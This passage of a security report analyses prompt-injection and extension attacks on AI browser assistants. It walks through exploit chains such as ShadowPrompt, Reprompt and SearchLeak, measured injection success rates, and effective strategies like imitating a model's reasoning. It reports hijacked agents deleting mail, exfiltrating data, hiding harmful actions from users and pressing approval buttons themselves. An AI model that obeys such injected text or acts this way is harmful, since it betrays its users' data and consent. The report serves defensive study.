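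Some products also used information from earlier conversations. Near the end of the tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed animals from pages they had visited on different sites. A hostile page could plant false information this way without any injected command. An agent that has summarised a fake bank's website might later give the fake bank's telephone number as the real one.

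### The working attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a theft only against Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page embedded a page from another site and included text telling the agent to cover the embedded page in any summary and type the summary into a form. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas wrote one that covered both pages and typed it into the form. The form then submitted itself, which gave the outer page's owner content from the other site.

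They also made the attack work in the other direction, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying because ordinary sites routinely embed other companies' material. The University of Washington compares it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's messages.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. The browser's own check compares two origins and gives the same result whatever the page's text, but an agent's refusal depends on how the model interprets that text. If an agent resists 99 of every 100 injections and a thousand people ask it to summarise a hostile page, about ten of them would lose data. The browser's check would have blocked a hostile script in all thousand cases.

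A vendor can also weaken or strengthen such a refusal without meaning to. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included embedded pages in its summaries, but later it consistently left them out. The researchers took this as a sign that the restriction came from the model's behaviour rather than the browser's design.

### What the tests assumed

The argument depends on the injection working, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner said they were not trying to develop sophisticated injections. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the theft but refused the simple instructions on the test page. In the demonstration where Claude ran a script in another origin's page, the user had to confirm the action. For those three products, the study shows what a successful injection would allow, but not how likely one is.

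In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published tests in which the user first had the agent handle private information on one page, such as a bank's, and then asked for something harmless on another page, where an attacker had left instructions. They tried 50 pairings of sites and ran the commercial browsers three times on each. Atlas wrote the private information into the second page in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers wrote these instructions by hand, without the automated refinement that raised success rates on the open-source agents.

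Atlas leaked private information most often into Google Forms, in 29 of 30 runs, and least often into GitHub, in 12 of 30. The attacker could control an entire form but only an issue or a comment on GitHub, and a form is also a natural place to enter personal details. The pages were synthetic imitations, and the agent already had the private information in its history, so Wang and colleagues did not test whether an injection could make Comet fetch new data from Gmail, as Brave's injection had.

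Even with no attacker, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied data from the embedded page into the outer page in every run. When the user visited the two pages one after the other, again with no injected text, BrowserOS copied nothing. The attacker therefore causes the leak between separate pages, while the leak from an embedded page is partly a design fault.

Existing web rules block some attacks that use embedded pages. A bank can forbid other sites to embed its pages, and browsers can withhold the bank's cookies when another site embeds it, so the embedded page shows nothing private. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that embedded pages on the modern web generally contain no secrets for this reason. The rules don't help when the hostile page is the embedded one, because the surrounding page loads normally with the user's session. They also don't help in attacks like Brave's, where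 the agent opens the private site itself.

Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe their responses as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, though the university later said that Perplexity had also declined. OpenAI's reason is normal for a bug report, but it leaves open the design question of what an agent can reach after an injection succeeds, and OpenAI itself had told users to expect some injections to succeed.

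### Why makers give agents the session

That warning was part of the launch of Atlas in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) says that the safeguards "will not stop every attack" and that an agent could steal data from sites where the user is logged in. According to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), Agent Mode also showed users a notice that attackers might "take actions as you on logged in sites".

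OpenAI offered the feature anyway because the tasks it had in mind need the user's accounts. In one of its examples, the agent takes a recipe, finds a grocery shop, fills the basket and orders the food, which requires the shop to know who the customer is. In another, the agent prepares a briefing from a team's past work documents, which are not public.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* makes a similar case. Its staff had used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft replies to email and file expense reports, all of which require logging in. Anthropic called browser-using AI "inevitable" and argued that a limited trial, starting with 1,000 subscribers, would reveal attacks that internal tests missed. It also reported that, in a test before it added new defences, Claude deleted a user's mail without checking because an email posing as an employer's security notice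 asked for messages to be deleted.

Willison (2025), commenting in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, praised Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. But he stood by the prediction he had made two days earlier, that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". Roesner and Kohlbrenner went nearly as far in their paper, recommending that users avoid agentic browsers for now. They give milder advice on the project's website, where they tell users to proceed with caution, single out Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts in any page, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer.

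Both companies gave users some control over access. Anthropic let them choose which sites Claude could use, and blocked it from categories such as financial services. Atlas paused on some sensitive sites until the user was watching. It also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent uses none of the browser's existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. Without those cookies, an agent couldn't have read the mailbox in Brave's demonstration or reordered the groceries. Trail of Bits recommends a similar separation but concedes that it removes much of these products' appeal.

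An agent needs the user's logged-in session to shop or answer mail, as the makers say, but that doesn't explain why it should have the session for everything else. The victim in Brave's example wanted a summary of a Reddit post. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to be able to open a mailbox and send email for that, and it obviously doesn't. The hard cases are tasks that combine a stranger's text with a private account, such as dealing with an inbox, where logging out would remove the risk but also make the task impossible.

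OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) reports that OpenAI split Atlas's functions between a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Chrome, where many people are already logged in to their accounts.

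## December 2025–July 2026: A page visit alone, compared with a clicked link

On 26 December 2025 the security firm Koi told Anthropic that any website could make its Claude for Chrome extension follow instructions, and that the user only had to open the site. Koi published the attack in March 2026 under the name ShadowPrompt. It is the clearest example of a page-view attack because the victim did not have to ask an assistant for anything, unlike the victims of EchoLeak, CamoLeak and Brave's attack on Comet.

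### ShadowPrompt

A web page can send messages to a browser extension that accepts them. Anthropic used this in a demonstration for new Claude users, in which a page on its site sent the extension a prompt and the extension passed it to the model. The extension accepted these messages from claude.ai and all its subdomains. This rule was looser than the same-origin policy, so anyone who could run a script on a single claude.ai subdomain could send prompts to Claude.

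Koi's researcher looked for such a subdomain and found one:

1. Anthropic uses a puzzle from another company, Arkose Labs, to check that visitors are human. Arkose's code ran on a claude.ai subdomain.
2. The current version of that code was sound, but the researcher tried earlier version numbers and found an old one still online.
3. The old version accepted messages from any website and put text from them into its own page without cleaning it. An attacker could therefore insert a script, which is a form of cross-site scripting.
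4. The attacker's page loaded the old version in an invisible frame and sent it a message containing a script. The script then ran on the claude.ai subdomain.
5. The script sent the extension a prompt, which arrived in Claude's sidebar as the user's request.

In Koi's demonstration, a malicious site used this to get a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The site could also open the sidebar if it was closed and control tabs in the background. The extension had more than three million users when Koi wrote about it.

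In ShadowPrompt, the extension delivered the attacker's text as the user's own message, so Claude made no error in treating it as a request. EchoLeak and CamoLeak relied on a model mistaking text from an email or page for a request, the confusion that Ye and colleagues' probes measured. A model that never made that mistake would still have obeyed the ShadowPrompt message, and training Claude to distrust web pages would not have helped. Claude could still have refused a request that it would refuse from anyone, but reading mail and opening files are ordinary requests, because people install the extension for those tasks.

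This also made the flaw easier to fix. Anthropic confirmed it within a day and released a version on 15 January 2026 that accepts messages only from the exact claude.ai origin. Koi's attack failed against the new version three days later. Like the same-origin policy, the new check does not depend on how a model reads the attacker's text.

Older copies of the extension remained vulnerable as long as Arkose's old code was online, so Anthropic, which had closed the report on 27 January, reopened it two days later. Koi told Arkose about the flaw on 3 February, and Arkose removed it 16 days later, on 19 February. That was 55 days after Koi's first report to Anthropic, so users of old copies would probably have been safe sooner if someone had told Arkose at the start.

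### The same weak point in nine other products

In *Site Isolation is Dead* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Lee, Keum and colleagues examined how requests reach the assistant in two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions. One of the extensions, Sider, had six million users.

Chrome and the browsers built on its code show each website in a separate renderer process, which draws the page and runs its scripts. This arrangement, called site isolation, is meant to keep an attacker who takes over one of these processes from reaching the user's other sites. The products in the study kept the user's prompts and the connection to the language model in a separate background process. The two kinds of process have to exchange messages so that the assistant can read pages.

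The researchers assumed that the attacker had already taken over the process displaying the attacker's page. They used that process to send the background process a forged message containing a prompt. All nine products were vulnerable because they did not verify that prompts came from the user. In one test, the hijacked agent fetched a paper that the victim had submitted to an academic conference. It could also send phishing emails in the victim's name. A second attack read the assistant's stored data, which could include past conversations and the keys for paid model services.

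Taking over a renderer process requires an unpatched memory error in the browser, so this attack is much harder than ShadowPrompt, which needed no flaw in Chrome. Such errors are still fairly common. Lee and colleagues counted 295 publicly listed Chrome flaws between January 2023 and December 2025, and on average at least one every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer process. Site isolation is meant to protect users until they install a patch. An agent that accepts commands from a renderer process removes much of that protection, because the attacker can use it to open other sites.

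The study left out closed products such as Comet and Atlas because the researchers wanted to read the source code. They recommend, among other things, checking where each prompt came from and limiting which processes can read the assistant's stored data. Both are changes to ordinary software, like Anthropic's fix.

### Links that contain a prompt

Many assistants also accept a prompt through a link, which people use to save or share a question. The prompt follows a question mark in the web address. Opening the link puts the prompt in the assistant's input box, and some assistants then run it at once. The assistant treats the text as the user's own, as Claude did in ShadowPrompt, but the user has to open the link.

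In October 2025 the security firm LayerX published an attack of this kind on Comet, which it named CometJacking. The link contained instructions for the assistant to collect its memory of earlier tasks and data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, and to send it all to an outside server. In tests, LayerX used one link to steal emails and another to steal calendar invitations. Perplexity had checks to stop private data from leaving, but Michelle Levy of LayerX told The Hacker News (2025) that "trivial obfuscation" was enough to get past them.

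LayerX had reported the attack on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report as not applicable. That response is hard to accept because a link had emptied a connected mailbox. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik also described a link whose text Comet treated as if the user had typed it.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) applied the idea to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim only has to click one genuine Microsoft link. The attack needs no typing, add-ons or connected accounts, and the theft continues even if the victim closes the Copilot tab straight away.

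Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from a web address before opening it, but only for the first request. When the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, the second request went through with the data intact. The attacker's server then answered each request with the next instruction, for example asking for the user's location and then for a summary of the user's last conversation. Copilot therefore received the first instruction as the user's words and the later ones as web page content, which the first instruction had told it to obey. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

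Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar flaw in its search page, which Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) made public on 15 June. The employee only had to click one microsoft.com link, without typing anything. The link contained instructions for Copilot to search the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

Microsoft had two defences against such images. The first converted Copilot's finished answer into plain text so that no image would load, but the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it and requested the image before the conversion. The second, a content security policy, should have blocked the request to the attacker's server. However, it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. Bing then sent the stolen text to that server in its own request, much as Microsoft Teams had done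 in EchoLeak a year earlier.

Varonis demonstrated the attack by stealing the subject line of an email containing a security code. Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, so the attack could also reach meeting notes and company files. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

The term "one-click" fits what Varonis tested, but the click may not have been necessary. LayerX notes that CometJacking also works when a page silently redirects the user to the link. Any web page can redirect a visitor without a click, so if an assistant runs a prompt as soon as the link opens, a hostile page can probably trigger it. The victim might notice the browser moving to the assistant, but the prompt would already be running.

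The simplest defence is to put the link's prompt in the text box and wait for the user to press Enter. Copilot Personal worked this way when Varonis tested another attack, CoSnitch, but a second, undocumented setting in the address made the prompt run on its own. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why such links could not run automatically. They reported it in December 2025, and according to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026.

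### ChatGPhish

In May 2026, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* described an attack that starts from a page the user asks ChatGPT to summarise. The researchers used a Firefox menu option that passes the open page to ChatGPT, though they stress that Firefox is not at fault. Text on the page caused ChatGPT to follow a normal summary with a false security alert about the user's account, including a link chosen by the attacker. The link looked like part of ChatGPT's answer.

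ChatGPT's web page loaded the attacker's images automatically, which revealed to the attacker the user's IP address, browser type and the time of ChatGPT's answer. To steal a password, the attacker also needed the user to click the false link or scan a QR code with a phone. The QR code is more worrying because the computer's security software doesn't check the page that the phone opens.

One of Permiso's reports to OpenAI had "Data Exfiltration" in its title, which overstates what the tests found. In the image attacks of 2023, the model added private text to an image's address. In these tests, the attacker fixed the address in advance, so the request could show that somebody had read the page but could not include the contents of the chat.

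OpenAI could not reproduce the issue in the first report. It marked a fuller report as not applicable, and later marked that one as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso published its findings on 29 May without reporting a fix.

### Where the click falls

An attack may need the victim to click before the attacker's instruction can reach the assistant, or it may do harm only if the victim later clicks a link that the hijacked assistant shows.

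| Attack | What the victim does besides clicking | Click for the instruction to enter | Click for harm to follow | How the model receives the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Opens a page | No | No | As the user's words |
| Reprompt | Nothing | Yes | No | As the user's words, then as page content |
| EchoLeak, link version | Asks Copilot a question | No | Yes | As the content of an email |
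| EchoLeak, final version | Asks Copilot a question | No | No | As the content of an email |
| CamoLeak, final version | Opens a pull request and asks Copilot about it | No | No | As page content |
| ChatGPhish | Opens a page and asks for a summary | No | No for tracking; a click or scan for phishing | As page content |

SearchLeak and CometJacking resemble Reprompt in needing a click only at the start.

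The last column matters as much as the number of clicks, because how the text arrives determines which defence can work. When it arrives as the user's words, nothing marks it as suspect to the model, but the software can check where it came from. When it arrives as page content, checking its origin helps little because the user did ask the assistant to read that page, so the defence depends on the model's resistance and on limits to what the assistant can do.

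Researchers published both kinds of attack on Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, in the same week of August 2026. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that ran the attacker's prompt in the session of whoever clicked it. Two days earlier, PromptArmor had published an attack that started from an uploaded file. According to The Hacker News (2026), the file was enough to make Rovo gather internal data and send it out without separate approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Atlassian has fixed the link attack. PromptArmor's attack still worked when the firm published it, and nobody has publicly confirmed a fix since.

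### What a click changes

A required click reduces the number of victims. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people visit a page and 1,000 of them use the targeted assistant. An attack that needs only a page view reaches all 1,000. If the attack needs a click on a link in the page, and 3% of those users click it, it reaches 30.

The comparison is less simple when the attacker targets a particular person, such as a company's finance director. The attacker can email the director a link but cannot make them visit a page. Most people reach pages by clicking something, so a page-view attack would usually begin with a click too. But that click could be on any link, including one in an advertisement, a shared document or one to an ordinary-looking article, and the director would see nothing suspicious on arrival.

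Specialists consider whether an attack needs a click when they rate its severity, but they did so inconsistently for SearchLeak. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, Microsoft scored it 6.5 because it required user interaction, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that no interaction was needed. Microsoft was right to count the click as user interaction under CVSS 3.1. The Next Web reports that Microsoft also rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but Microsoft's published classification puts data theft that needs a click one level lower.

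#### What filters and training can catch

The victim's employer can inspect a link before any harm is done. The usual check is of the domain name, and the Reprompt and SearchLeak links would probably have passed it because their domains belonged to Microsoft. Varonis advises security teams to also check the rest of the address for prompts that contain web code or ask for data to be put into an image. Such a filter can catch attacks like SearchLeak but may miss Reprompt, because the first prompt can be short and look harmless while the attacker's server supplies the rest.

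Staff training has the same weakness, because it teaches people to hover over a link and check where it leads, and these links lead where they appear to. Dor Yardeni of Varonis told The Hacker News that people should avoid links from unknown sources, especially those related to AI assistants, even when the domain is genuine. This is sensible advice, but following it means distrusting a kind of link that ordinary websites now use.

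Neither measure does much against a click that comes at the end of an attack. EchoLeak's link version and ChatGPhish put the link in the assistant's own answer, so it never passes through a mail filter, and the user is more likely to trust it there than in a stranger's email. ShadowPrompt used no such link, only a web page that a filter would have had to recognise as hostile.

#### What evidence remains

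When an attacker puts a prompt in a link, the address contains the attacker's first instruction and may survive in an email, a chat message or the browser's history. Microsoft publishes searches that customers can use to find such links in their email and Teams messages. If a customer's mail filter logs clicks, another search lists the people who clicked.

That record shows who opened the link but not always what the attacker took. In Reprompt, the later instructions came from the attacker's server, and Varonis warns that the first prompt doesn't reveal what data left the account. An attack that changes the assistant's memory can leave even less evidence. CoSnitch included a web page that made Copilot save the attacker's instruction when the user asked for a summary. Varonis found that the only trace was an entry in Copilot's memory settings, which most people never open, and that the instruction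 stayed in force after the user changed passwords.

ShadowPrompt's script passed its prompt to the extension inside the browser, so there was no link for an investigator to find. Claude's sidebar showed a request that appeared to come from the user, so an employer investigating a leak might reasonably have concluded that the employee had made the request.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies already target the public with links that contain prefilled prompts. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts meant to alter an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance.

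The prompts were behind buttons or links that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some also contained advertising copy for the assistant to save. All the cases involved real businesses, including one that sold security products, and none involved known criminals.

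Microsoft traced the businesses' method to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The makers promote the tools as a way to appear more often in AI answers. This explains how the practice spread so widely and quickly.

Microsoft found that companies try this, but did not measure how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The aim was to influence recommendations, which is much less serious than stealing mail. But the same kind of link could contain a more harmful prompt, and people used to these buttons will have less reason to hesitate before clicking a hostile one.

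These users clicked deliberately to get a summary. They did not agree to the second half of the prompt, which most of them probably never read. Microsoft advises hovering over such a button to check the full address. It would be better for assistants to show the whole prompt and wait for the user to confirm it, and to ask separately before saving anything to memory.

### Clicks that no person made

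In July 2026, Manifold Security published a flaw in Claude for Chrome that involved no click by anyone. In late April, LayerX had found a related flaw, ClaudeBleed, that let another extension, even one with no special permissions, control Claude by running a script on claude.ai. Claude's extension checked that a message came from the right site but not which script had sent it, so the exact-origin rule that had stopped ShadowPrompt did not help.

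Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), this was an improvement because scripts could no longer send Claude arbitrary text. But three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, most recent Google document and calendar. Clicking a button on claude.ai started a task, and the extension did not check whether a person or a script had clicked it, so another extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could forge the click. Browsers label clicks made by scripts, and Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would check the label.

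By default, the user had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. If the user had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran without any prompt. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the first case and 9.6 in the second. In both cases, the victim must already have installed a hostile extension, or one that an attacker has taken over, so visiting a page is not enough.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found that the code still accepted forged clicks. Anthropic released another version on 16 July, but Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* leaves it unclear whether that version fixes the flaw. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists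 the finding among four attacks on AI agents that separate teams published within about ten days.

Because a script can forge a click, the log of a one-click attack may not prove that the user pressed the button. Rejecting scripted clicks would close this route, and the change is so small that Anthropic should have made it in May. But a click shows consent only if it comes from a person who could see what it would do, and this change would not guarantee that. In Hossen's tests, a hijacked agent pressed the approval button itself, and a browser may well record an agent's click as genuine. People who used the "Summarize with AI" buttons did click, but they didn't know what else they were asking for.

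Extensions have since given attackers control of other assistants in a similar way. Cubbins (2026), in *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI*, reports that in September researchers used one extension to take over the assistants in Chrome, Edge and three other browsers. The extension could read files and spy through the camera.

In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which runs commands on their computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even from a browser on a different one. A hostile extension on a home computer could therefore expose a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent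 on the user's machine.

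## November 2025–December 2026: How often models obey injected text, and whether criminals use it

An attack through text on a page works only if the model obeys the text, and developers now publish how often that happens. When Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome in August 2025, attacks in its own tests succeeded 23.6% of the time, and 11.2% after it added protections to the mode in which Claude acts without asking. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". In 2026 Anthropic reported rates at or close to zero. Much of that drop is probably real improvement, but each figure also depends on which attacks the testers tried.

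### Training the model and screening what it reads

Developers first try to change the model itself. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well. It puts injected instructions into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's 2026 announcement of the extension's release to all paying users, describes a growing library of such attacks, collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to help train the next one.

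Software around the model also screens what it reads. Anthropic's probes scan each page or email that Claude opens for signs of an injection. A detection triggers a warning to Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user, but it does not block the page. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the model still makes the final decision. Microsoft had a classifier with a similar job in 2025, and the EchoLeak email got past it.

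A newer classifier compares what Claude is about to do, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match. This gives the filter some of the context that Chang and colleagues thought it would need. The classifier also replaces some user approvals, because the extension now approves actions it judges safe unless the user turns that setting off.

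Comparing an assistant's actions with the user's requests should work well when a request for a summary leads to a money transfer, but less well when the harmful action resembles the task, such as when an assistant sorting email marks an important message as read. It would also have done little against ShadowPrompt, where the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request, so the resulting action would have matched it.

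### Anthropic's browser tests

In November 2025 Anthropic tested four models with an adaptive automated attacker that tried and combined many injection techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Improved safeguards |
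|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards barely helped, while the improved ones cut every model's rate by at least four-fifths. But these are rates per attack, and the attacker had many attempts. At 1.4%, an attacker whose 100 attempts all reached Opus 4.5 would expect one or two successes per environment on average, although a few weak environments may account for most of them. Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

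Anthropic later retired a test from the same period because attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. It moved to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. On the new test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 17.6% of cases without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025. Those safeguards had reduced the same model's rate by 83% on the earlier test, but reduced it by only 5% on this one. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic also changed how it graded the results and let the model reason at length before acting. Even so, it suggests that a safeguard's success rate mostly reflects how well it stops attacks its makers already knew.

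The newer models did much better on the harder test. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.8% of cases. With the current probes and action classifier, the success rate was 0% for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic checked Fable 5's failures by hand and describes them all as low in severity. Anthropic tells users that the rate for an earlier model, Opus 4.8, is less than 0.08%, but that figure comes from internal testing with known techniques.

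A score of 0% is also hard to interpret without the sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios in Opus 5's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no success about one time in 20 (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The true rate for scenarios of that kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 2.3%. The result shows even less about kinds of attack that the test left out.

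Anthropic has newer models than Opus 5. The blogger thezvi reviewed their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in November 2026.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

Retries raise the attacker's chances considerably, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs contests in attacking AI models. The last column shows the rate if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance.

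| Attempts against Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The model probably resists some attacks almost every time and fails quickly against others, which would explain the gap at 100 attempts. A persistent attacker will not always succeed, but the success rate rises from 4.7% to 63% with repeated attempts, which is little comfort to a company that has to withstand one. Opus 4.5 still resisted attacks better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for which The Decoder gives success rates as high as 92%.

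Results also depend on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A browser agent is much closer to the second case.

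On a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic writes that Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests were in resistance to injection, including in browser use.

### A public competition with 464 attackers

Anthropic designed most of these tests itself. The best evidence for a comparison that includes OpenAI and Google comes from a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Gray Swan ran the competition with backing from several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the paper's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

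Each scenario placed an agent partway through an ordinary task. Participants could write in one place an attacker might plausibly control, such as an email or a web advertisement, and tried to make the agent do a specific thing the user would not want. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what had happened. The contest hid the models' names so that participants would not all choose the one reputed to be weakest.

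In all, 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The success rate was 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT models were also well below the average.

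These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counts as successful only if the agent also hides the action in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid it in only 23.7% of cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Users may care little whether an agent discloses a harmful action, such as emptying their mailbox, after taking it.

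Agents that used tools such as email or shopping services failed most often, at 4.82%. The rate was 3.13% for agents that worked through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and 2.51% for coding agents. The screenshot group is the closest to browser use. Opus 4.5 had its highest failure rate in that group, at 1.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate reached 16.2%.

#### Which attacks worked

Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in the attempts, and each attempt used four on average. Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely on style to work out who is speaking.

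| Strategy | Success rate | Attempts using it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.3% | 13,878 |
| Tell the model to stop checking or doubting | 4.1% | 13,494 |
| Promise rewards or threaten punishment | 4.0% | 6,575 |

The best strategy did not do much better than the average over all attempts, which was 3.2%. The choice of model mattered much more, since attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Kimi K2 resisted attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their test scores were similar.

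Success varied far more between individual texts than between strategies. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. A single participant wrote all 63 versions of it.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant a visitor uses would therefore do best to develop the text against the most resistant one. Newer models can be better at resisting reused attacks, which succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

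Participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker often lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. That bound is less reliable for a public product, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it.

### Why a small rate matters on a busy page

A malicious email reaches one mailbox, but a malicious page gets a new chance with every visitor. Suppose 500 people open a page with an assistant that reads it, and the attack succeeds in 0.5% of those views. The chance that it fails with one visitor is 0.995, so:

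Chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

Expected number of victims = 500 × 0.005 = 2.5

The attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding against at least one visitor, although each visitor's risk is only 0.5%. No visitor sees more than one failed attempt.

The 92% depends on treating views as independent, which they are not. The same model reads the same text each time, so text that works on one visitor will probably work on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. If the attempts had been independent, at the competition's success rates, only around one in 100 would have.

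Suppose, for example, that only one injected text in 100 ever works on the model, and that a text that works succeeds on half of all views. The average success rate is still 0.5%, and the expected number of victims among 500 visitors is still 2.5. But a page with one randomly chosen text now has only about a 1% chance of harming anyone, and if it does, it harms about 250 visitors.

An attacker who tests texts in advance and publishes only one that works could expect those 250 victims, so the calculation with independent views understates the danger from skilled attackers and overstates it from careless ones. The result would also depend on which assistants visitors use, since some are much more resistant than others, and on whether a developer notices the attack and blocks it before later visitors arrive.

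### BioShocking

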